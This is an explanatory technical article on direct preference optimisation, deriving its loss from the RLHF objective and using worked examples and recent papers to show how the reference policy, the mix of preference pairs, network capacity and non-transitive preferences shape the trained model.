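# How direct preference optimisation depends on its reference policy and its preference pairs

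## What RLHF consists of, and which parts DPO removes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF fits a second model to the judgements, then trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that the second model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs in a single stage, which removes the second model and the trial and error. Its loss function takes a few lines of code.

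DPO spread quickly, although it took until the autumn of 2023 for people to find settings that worked, in particular very low learning rates (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025, latest edition November 2026). Zephyr-β, Tülu 2, Llama 3 Instruct and many others followed. Lambert's companion *Lecture 6* lists SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the models from the second half of 2025 whose developers used DPO or a close relative. It describes DPO as a way to get a solid model rather than the best one, since most large laboratories have the resources for methods with higher peak performance.

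DPO has fewer components than RLHF but depends more on its inputs. The trained model reflects the preference pairs and how often each kind of pair occurs. It also reflects the reference policy, a frozen model whose probabilities DPO uses as the baseline for measuring every change. RLHF uses both inputs too, but has other components between them and the trained model.

### The RLHF pipeline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, calculating it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, the model viewed as this probability distribution is called a policy. The probability of response y given prompt x is usually written π(y|x).

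Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they show the model prompts with good responses and raise the probability of those responses. The standard example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired 40 contractors to write and judge responses, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

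The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each prompt, and labellers say which they prefer. In an early application to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four responses, so that reading prompts took up a smaller share of their time. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

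To turn such choices into a training signal, developers need an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

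Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If labellers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model therefore implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It also rules out cycles, in which labellers usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

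The reward model supplies the scores. Developers usually build it by adding a small layer to the fine-tuned language model, so that it outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt x and response y. They then train it to make the observed choices as likely as possible by minimising −log σ( r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) ) averaged over the pairs, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. Lambert calls the result a proxy objective. It stands in for what people want, and it is trained on only a sample of their stated preferences.

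In the last stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses that did better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO also needs a network called the critic to estimate how much reward to expect. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count the critic's computation and memory among the burdens of RLHF. A training run therefore uses four networks, which are the policy, the reference, the reward model and the critic.

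Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score responses that nobody had compared. Labellers later preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Left to itself, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the full objective becomes:

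maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β·KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from the policy π

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the policy and reference are identical and grows as they diverge. The reference π_ref is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty, with larger values keeping the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

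Developers can also repeat these steps. Ziegler and colleagues describe a version that keeps collecting comparisons and periodically refits the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took some of their comparisons from policies already trained with PPO, though most came from the supervised models.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from exactly this objective and solves it on paper. Take a single prompt x. Since the KL term is an average over the policy's own responses, both terms fit under one average:

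maximise over π: E[ r(x,y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then moves the reward inside the fraction:

minimise over π: E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) ) ) ]

This is nearly a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator, added up over all possible responses, does not come to 1, so it is not a probability distribution. Its sum is

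Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)

and dividing by Z(x) repairs the fault. The repair leaves behind a term, −log Z(x), which no choice of policy can affect. What remains is a true KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

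Researchers knew this formula well before 2023. It was hard to use, because Z(x) runs over every possible response to the prompt and even an estimate is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. So it cancels:

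P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( β·log( π∗(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π∗(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

The probability of a human choice now depends on two language models and β, with no reward model in sight. (The cancellation needs both responses to answer the same prompt, which is why DPO cannot use a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another as a pair.) The last step is to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π∗ and to fit it as one would fit a reward model, by making the recorded choices as likely as possible:

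L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β·log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − β·log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ) ]

This is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward of a response is β·log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if training has made it less likely.

A model's margin is its log-probability of the chosen response minus its log-probability of the rejected one. The loss for a pair can then be written as −log σ( β × (policy margin − reference margin) ), so the reference contributes only one number per pair, its margin. Because the reference never changes in the standard method, developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory.

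The gradient, the direction in which training moves the model's parameters, shows what each pair does. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward:

∇L = −β·E[ σ( r̂(x,y_r) − r̂(x,y_c) ) · ( ∇log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r|x) ) ]

The bracket at the end pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The σ factor in front sets how hard. At the start of a normal run policy and reference are the same model, both implicit rewards are zero, and every pair gets a weight of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Once the chosen response leads by 2 in implicit reward the weight has fallen to 0.12. A pair that the model orders wrongly by the same amount gets 0.88. (Readers who check the algebra should use the gradient in the main text of Rafailov and colleagues; their appendix has the two responses the wrong way round inside σ. Lambert's derivation agrees with the main text.)

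Training can keep lowering a response's log-probability indefinitely, but this weighting limits how far DPO does so, because a pair the model already separates well has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weighting. On a summarisation task, the resulting model filled its summaries with one word repeated over and over.

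Rafailov and colleagues prove that expressing the reward through a policy does not narrow the range of preferences that DPO can represent. Reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, so they form one family. Each family has exactly one member that takes the form of an implicit reward. The proof assumes that the reference gives every response a probability above zero. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network has finite capacity and finite data, so the derivation does not show whether DPO and RLHF would still arrive at the same model.

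### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β be 1. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the worst response is the most likely. The exponential factors are e⁰ = 1, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z ≈ 2.15. Dividing by that sum gives the best policy, with probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34.

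| Response | Reward | Skewed reference | Best policy | Uniform reference | Best policy | Reference with a gap | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Second | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Third | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

With the skewed reference, the second response is the most likely under the best policy, even though the third has a higher reward. With a uniform reference, the third response gets two thirds of the probability. The rewards and β are the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the reference policy.

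The example also works in reverse, from policy to reward, which is the direction DPO uses. The logarithm of the best policy's probability divided by the skewed reference's is −0.77 for the first response, 0.23 for the second and 1.23 for the third. Each of these implicit rewards is the original reward minus log Z, which is 0.77. Subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, and comparisons can reveal only those differences.

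In the last two columns, the third response has a reference probability of zero, so the best policy never produces it, however large its reward. Real language models seldom produce an exact zero, because their output layer gives every token some positive probability. But they produce extremely small probabilities all the time, and for those β matters a great deal. A reward advantage of 2 multiplies the odds of a response by about 7 when β is 1, and by about 485 million when β is 0.1, the default in the original experiments. A small β can therefore raise a response that is very unlikely under the reference. Whether it raises the right one depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the pairs include those that the trained or the best policy would produce.

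### When the model that wrote the pairs is missing

In principle, DPO has two steps. The first is to sample two responses to each prompt from the reference and have people label them, and the second is to minimise the loss. The reference is then also the response source, meaning whoever or whatever wrote the responses. Rafailov and colleagues expected practice to differ, because people would rather reuse a public dataset than pay for a new one. They advise using the fine-tuned model that generated the pairs as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they advise making a substitute by fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses alone, and starting DPO from there. This substitute is meant to reduce the mismatch between the unknown model that generated the data and the reference in the loss.

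The three experiments in the DPO paper differ in how closely the reference policy matches the model that generated the preference data. For film reviews with positive sentiment, the reference generated the data itself. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a sentiment classifier to label the six possible pairs from each set of four. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used human preferences that another team had collected on a different but similarly trained model. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses from an unidentified large model. No matching fine-tuned model existed, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the chosen responses and used that as the reference.

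GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred that dialogue model's responses to the dataset's chosen responses more often than not, and no other computationally efficient method in the comparison achieved this. The result shows that DPO can succeed with a substitute reference, but not that this substitute is the best one, because the experiment tested no other reference.

### What goes and what stays

| Ingredient | In RLHF | In DPO |
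|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | Learns scores from the pairs | Removed: policy and reference together define an implicit reward |
| Sampling during training | The policy writes new responses throughout | Removed: the policy only computes probabilities of existing responses |
| Scoring of new responses | The reward model scores each one | Removed |
| KL penalty on the policy's own samples | Part of the objective at every step | Removed: the loss compares policy and reference only on responses in the pairs |
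| Critic | PPO needs one to estimate expected reward | Removed |
| Preference labels | Train the reward model | Kept: train the policy |
| Bradley–Terry assumption | In the reward model's loss | Kept: in the policy's loss |
| Reference policy | Anchor of the KL penalty | Kept: sets the reference margin of every pair |
| β | Weight of the KL penalty | Kept: scale of the implicit reward |
| Prompts and pair distribution | Pairs train the reward model; further prompts need no labels | Kept: the labelled pairs are all the training data |

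The fourth row is easy to misread because people often say that DPO keeps the KL constraint. This is true in the sense that its loss is derived from a KL-penalised objective and β still sets the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy. However, RLHF measures that distance on responses sampled from the current policy, so the penalty rises at once if the policy starts to produce strange text. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training. Its loss contains log-ratios only for the responses in the dataset, so the policy can move a long way from the reference on other responses without any direct effect on the loss.

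A reward model also generalises from the labellers' judgements to prompts and responses they never saw, and PPO can then train on those. In DPO, the policy network itself must do this generalising. Rafailov and colleagues left open how this compares with learning from an explicit reward, but their first results favoured DPO. Against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. On news articles, which neither had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%, although PPO had also used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO baselines dated from early 2023. Lambert reviewed later comparisons that held the data constant and found DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning. Lambert suggests that one likely reason is that DPO trains on responses written by earlier or other models.

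The missing reward model also matters to anyone overseeing the training, such as a safety team or an outside auditor. In RLHF the reward model exists before the policy has changed. An overseer can measure how often it agrees with comparisons held back from training, and can test which response it scores higher in pairs that differ only in length or flattery. If it rewards the wrong thing, they can correct the data and fit it again before any language model has learned from it. When a finished policy misbehaves, the stored reward model also helps to locate the fault, which is in the reward if the bad behaviour scores high and in the optimisation if it scores low.

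DPO removes that checkpoint because its implicit reward forms only as the policy trains. An overseer can use the trained policy, the reference and β to compute this reward for any response, and standard DPO code reports it during training, but by then the policy has already changed. The overseer can also fit a separate reward model to the same pairs and inspect that. This would reveal much about the data, such as a preference for long answers, but it would not be the reward that shaped the policy.

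The implicit reward can also overstate how well the policy ranks responses. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a version of Mistral-7B with β at 0.1 and tested it on held-out pairs. The implicit reward ranked the better response higher in 72% of the pairs. The policy gave the better response the higher probability in only 50%, up from 44% before training.

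The two figures differ because of the reference margin. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, which makes the rejected response about 148 times as likely. After training, the policy gives them log-probabilities of −38 and −37. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.2, so the pair counts as correct when measured by implicit reward, although the rejected response is still about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one under the trained policy.

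Neither figure measures the quality of the responses the model generates. In the same run, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with reference answers, rose from 7.6 to 14.0 while its ranking accuracy stayed at chance. Anyone overseeing a DPO run therefore has to sample responses from the trained policy and judge those.

The reward model is an imperfect safeguard because it is a proxy, accurate at best near the text it was trained on. A good result on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that it will correctly score the responses a policy finds once it starts to optimise against the scores, which is why RLHF needs a KL penalty. DPO has no separate reward model, so the overseer of a run cannot examine the training objective on its own, and reject it if necessary, before it affects the policy. The overseer must instead inspect the other inputs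 that are available before training, which are the preference pairs and their labels, the models that wrote the responses, and the margins that the reference policy assigns to the pairs.

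## When DPO and RLHF give the same model, and when the mix of pairs decides the result

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same best policy, but a real network cannot express every distribution, labels are limited, and preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. How much this matters depends partly on the pair distribution, which is how often each prompt and pair of responses appear together in the training data. If the theory's assumptions hold, the pair distribution affects only how quickly and precisely training finds the best policy, but if they fail, it can determine whether training makes the model better or worse.

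### Conditions for the same result

DPO and RLHF both reach the best policy for the true reward if the following conditions all hold. Labellers' preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model for that reward. The policy network must be able to express the best policy, which means that some setting of its parameters gives an implicit reward equal to the true one, apart from a constant for each prompt. RLHF also needs a reward model that can express the true reward. There must be enough labels to determine how often people prefer one response to the other in each pair.

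Finally, the pairs must cover the responses. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this requirement as a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links every two responses to the same prompt. If there are comparisons of A with B and B with C, adding the two reward gaps gives the gap between A and C. If the only comparisons are of A with B and C with D, the gap between A and C can't be determined.

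Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that DPO and RLHF give the same policy when data is unlimited and optimisation is exact. Under these conditions, RLHF's reward model recovers the true reward and its second stage finds the best policy, which also minimises the DPO loss.

The pair distribution drops out of this result for a simple reason. Suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and the policy's implicit reward predicts a probability of q. Averaged over many labels, the loss on this pair is

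−p·log q − (1−p)·log(1−q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the labels, the loss that remains even when the prediction is perfect. The KL term is zero only when q equals p. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the whole loss is therefore a constant plus the sum of these KL terms, each multiplied by the frequency of its pair. If one policy makes every term zero, it minimises the sum whatever the frequencies are, provided that every pair needed to link the responses has a nonzero frequency.

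Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods can agree only if the reference margin of every pair is also above −(reward gap)/β. Below that threshold, the best RLHF policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, whereas DPO, on their account, keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. However, their proof treats each pair as if labellers always chose the same response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers sometimes choose the weaker response, and those labels stop the increase exactly at the RLHF optimum.

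The skewed reference in the earlier worked example shows this. Its margin between the responses with rewards 2 and 1 was −1.10, below the threshold of −1, and the best policy, which also minimises the DPO loss, left the weaker response slightly ahead. According to the proof's own appendix, the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid on either side of the threshold. Below it, both methods leave the rejected response ahead.

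Yang and colleagues' assumption describes many real datasets, which hold one label per pair. A single label makes p equal to 1, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows and never reaches a minimum. The result depends on when training stops and on how the network generalises between similar pairs. This happens because the condition on labels fails, which it can do at any reference margin.

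### What the pair distribution changes when the conditions hold

With limited data, how often each pair is compared determines how precisely its reward gap can be estimated. Suppose the true reward falls by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, so that labellers prefer A to B, and B to C, 73% of the time. If a dataset has 9,900 comparisons between A and B and 100 between B and C, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.02 for A and B but 0.23 for B and C. An even split of the 10,000 comparisons gives about 0.03 for each. The estimates from both splits converge to the same values as the dataset grows, but the uneven split needs many more comparisons in total to establish the order of B and C.

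Pukdee and colleagues generalise this with two quantities, the reward gap and connectivity. An estimation error reverses the order of two responses only if it is larger than the true reward gap between them. Connectivity is low when two score functions can nearly agree on all the pairs in the data and still disagree about the responses that matter at test time. Their bound on the average squared error in the reward gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

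They also measured reward gaps and connectivity on real data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Training on pairs from UltraFeedback itself gave 82% accuracy, and training on SHP, which consists of Reddit answers, gave 78%. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave 74% and 75%. SHP had the smallest reward gaps but the highest connectivity, more than four times that of HH-RLHF. The results fit the theory only loosely, because PKU-SafeRLHF had the lowest connectivity but did slightly better than HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in subject, labellers and sources, so this comparison cannot isolate one cause.

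### When the policy cannot express the reward

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot set each response's probability independently. Training that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. The policy can therefore express only some implicit rewards, and the true reward may not be among them. If it is not, no setting of the parameters can represent the preferences behind the data, which is called misspecification.

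Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO does then. Out of all the implicit rewards r that the policy can express, it selects the one that minimises

Σ n(y₁,y₂) · KL( p*(y₁,y₂) ‖ p_r(y₁,y₂) )

where n is the number of comparisons between two responses, p* is the true preference probability and p_r is the probability that r predicts. This is the same weighted sum as before, but now no policy can bring every term to zero. DPO projects the true reward onto the set that the policy can express, and the pair counts are the weights of the projection. A better fit on the common pairs comes at the expense of the rare ones.

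Their example has one prompt, three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter θ:

π_θ = (e^θ, e^−θ, 1) / (1 + e^θ + e^−θ)

The reference is the policy at θ = 0, which gives each response a probability of one third. Raising θ moves probability towards response 1 and away from response 2, and lowering it does the opposite. No value of θ makes responses 1 and 2 both more likely than response 3, even though both have higher rewards.

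When β is 2, the implicit rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 2θ, −2θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO matches their true gap of 1 by solving 2θ = 1, so θ is 0.5. If nearly all are between responses 1 and 2, where the true gap is −1, then 4θ = −1 and θ is −0.25. If nearly all are between responses 2 and 3, where the true gap is 2, then −2θ = 2 and θ is −1.

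| Pairs in the data | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | Expected reward − 2·KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reference) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Only 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.722 |
| Only 1 and 2 | −0.25 | 0.25, 0.42, 0.33 | 1.09 | 1.052 |
| Only 2 and 3 | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.888 |
| All three equally often | −0.21 | 0.27, 0.41, 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.048 |
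| RLHF optimum | −0.33 | 0.23, 0.45, 0.32 | 1.13 | 1.055 |

In the second row, DPO makes the model worse than it was before training. The labels are sound, because labellers do prefer response 1 to response 3, and the calculation assumes an unlimited number of labels. But this policy can only make response 1 more likely by making response 2, the best of the three, less likely. RLHF cannot make the model worse if its reward model is accurate. Its second stage could always stay at the reference, where the penalty is zero, so the policy it chooses must have an expected reward at least as high as the reference's.

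"Only" in the table means "almost only", because if the data never included response 2, RLHF's reward model could not learn its reward either. If a small share of comparisons involved response 2, the reward model would learn all three rewards from unlimited data, while DPO would still end up close to θ = 0.5. A less extreme mix can also do harm. If the other two pairs are equally common, training lowers the expected reward once comparisons of responses 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the data. Good coverage does not prevent the failure either, since the reference gives every response a probability of one third.

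The policy in the row for responses 2 and 3 has the highest expected reward in the table, 1.42, compared with 1.32 for the best policy with no restriction on its form. However, it scores lower than the untrained reference on the full objective, which subtracts the KL penalty. Its divergence from the reference is 0.27, so at β = 2 the penalty is 0.53 and the score is 0.89. Someone who wanted a reward of 1.42 and accepted that much change could have used RLHF with β set to about 1. DPO moved the policy that far at β = 2 only because it was matching the gap between responses 2 and 3, which this policy can do only by moving a long way from the reference.

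### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so the policy does not have to be distorted to fit the pairs. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels without any change to the policy, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the result of RLHF.

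To find these, Gopalan and colleagues approximate RLHF for a large β, when the policy stays close to the reference. In that region, a change in the rewards affects the RLHF policy only through an average over responses from the reference. The quantity averaged is the change in a response's reward multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. If the average is zero, the change does not affect the policy.

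In the three-response example, the gradients at the reference are 1, −1 and 0, so any offsets that are equal for responses 1 and 2 pass the test. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express with θ = −0.25 at β = 2, and offsets of (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO reaches this θ for any mix of pairs that links the three responses, including mixes that lead DPO to a positive θ.

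The exact RLHF optimum is −0.33, and the difference is due to the approximation. At β = 10 the approximate answer is −0.050 and the exact one is −0.053. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the error falls below any chosen tolerance once β is large enough, but they do not say how large that is for a language model. The theory is most accurate when neither method changes the model much, but at DPO's original default of β = 0.1 the policy can move far from the reference.

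The practical algorithm also departs from the theory. A language model usually has many more parameters than its preference dataset has responses, and the exact restriction would then normally allow only an offset of zero. For large models, the researchers instead apply a soft penalty to each batch and add a term that keeps the offsets from shrinking to zero.

AuxDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in experiments by Gopalan and colleagues. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. They also tested how well three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters ranked chosen responses above rejected ones, and AuxDPO did better in all twelve comparisons.

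AuxDPO also had a clear advantage in further runs with most of the network frozen, which makes misspecification worse. That supports the paper's explanation. But none of the experiments includes RLHF, so they do not show that AuxDPO achieves its purpose of coming closer to the RLHF policy. Separate offsets for each response might also help for other reasons, for example by absorbing wrong labels.

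### Which of the two networks falls short

So far we have assumed that RLHF has a perfect reward model. In practice the reward model is also a finite network, and it is sometimes much smaller than the policy. OpenAI, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. Shi and colleagues analyse the different combinations of reward model and policy limits, again assuming unlimited data. They judge each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

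| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both networks can express the same rewards; otherwise either |

Their example for the second row uses essentially the same one-parameter family of policies, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. DPO stays at the reference for any β, however large the rewards. Moving θ in either direction would treat responses 1 and 2 differently, though labellers like them equally, and would fit one of the remaining pairs better only by fitting the other worse. RLHF with a small β moves almost all the probability to one of the two good responses, because that is the only way to make the bad one rare. Shi and colleagues prove that this gap can remain even in a version of DPO that keeps drawing new pairs from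 the current policy. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, DPO even moves in the wrong direction.

For the third row, Shi and colleagues keep these rewards and restrict the reward model in the same way, but let the policy take any form. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF learns nothing, while DPO finds the best policy.

They tested the table with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on prompts about safety, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layer block and output. RLHF did better with the weak policy and the exact reward, while DPO did better with the full policy and the weak reward model, and also when both were weak. The DPO runs in these tests used fresh pairs from the policy. Each result comes from three random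 seeds with one small model, so the tests illustrate the theory but don't establish which row of the table applies to a large model today.

A policy may be weaker than a reward model of the same size at representing preferences. A reward model scores a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one token at a time. To represent the same preferences, the policy must also reflect, at every token, how the reference would probably continue and how good the results would be. Shi and colleagues show that this can turn a simple reward into a complicated target for the policy.

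The same difficulty affects how much data each method needs. In a constructed task with two-token responses and d features, of which only k affect the reward, a reward model's error after n comparisons can shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's rate is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. But the reward model only achieves its faster rate with a fitting method that searches for the few relevant features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

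Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a similar explanation for RLHF's advantage in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. When judging a response is easier than writing one, a reward model has a simpler function to learn and may need fewer examples. They saw no reason for data requirements to differ when the reward model and policy can express the same functions.

### When no reward can explain the preferences

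All of these results assume that labellers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, examine what happens if they do not. They work with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of preferring one response divided by the probability of preferring the other. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference between two scores, and such differences cancel around any triangle of responses:

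(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₁) = 0

Real preferences can break this rule even if every labeller is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of labellers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has log-odds of 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 instead of zero.

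Preferences without a cycle can also break the rule. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time, the order is consistent, but Bradley–Terry would require them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle add up to 1, when they should add up to 0.

Wills and colleagues call the sum around a triangle its curl. Their overall measure, the triangle-curl, is the average of the squared sum over three responses drawn at random, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that the lowest excess loss DPO can reach, compared with a perfect predictor of preferences, is at most

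(1/8) × (squared error of the network in matching the best possible scores) + (1/24) × (triangle-curl)

A larger network can shrink the first term towards zero, but the second depends only on the preferences. Even a complex network gives each response one score, so the differences between scores sum to zero around any triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues also prove that the excess loss is at least a fixed multiple of the triangle-curl if the scores are bounded and no preference is close to unanimous.

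In the example with three groups of labellers, when all pairs are equally common, the best scores are all equal, so they predict 50% for every comparison. Drawing the responses uniformly with replacement gives a triangle-curl of 0.96. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.040 on the excess loss of an ideal network, and the actual excess loss is 0.038.

When some pairs are compared more often than others, the data collector unknowingly decides which response ranks first. If comparisons of C and A are very rare, the scores fit the other two pairs and rank A first and C last. These scores imply that 80% of labellers prefer A to C, when in fact two thirds prefer C. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.57, B 0.29 and C 0.14. If comparisons of B and C are very rare, C ranks first with a probability of 0.57.

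RLHF has the same problem because its reward model also gives each response one score and uses the same loss. If both networks are flexible enough, the two methods produce the same policy from the same pairs, and that policy does not match the labellers' preferences.

More data does not solve the problem either. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a small Bradley–Terry model to artificial preferences that violated the assumption. After 131,072 comparisons, its predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences satisfied the assumption.

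The size of the triangle-curl in real preference data is unknown. Wills and colleagues report no experiments and leave a method for estimating it to future work. Pukdee and colleagues offer a rougher check, based on how a dataset was made. If its makers draw the chosen and rejected responses independently from two sources, the Bradley–Terry model holds. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the "good" source to its probability under the "bad" one, which may differ from what people value. If the makers instead produce each chosen response by editing the rejected one, the model may not fit.

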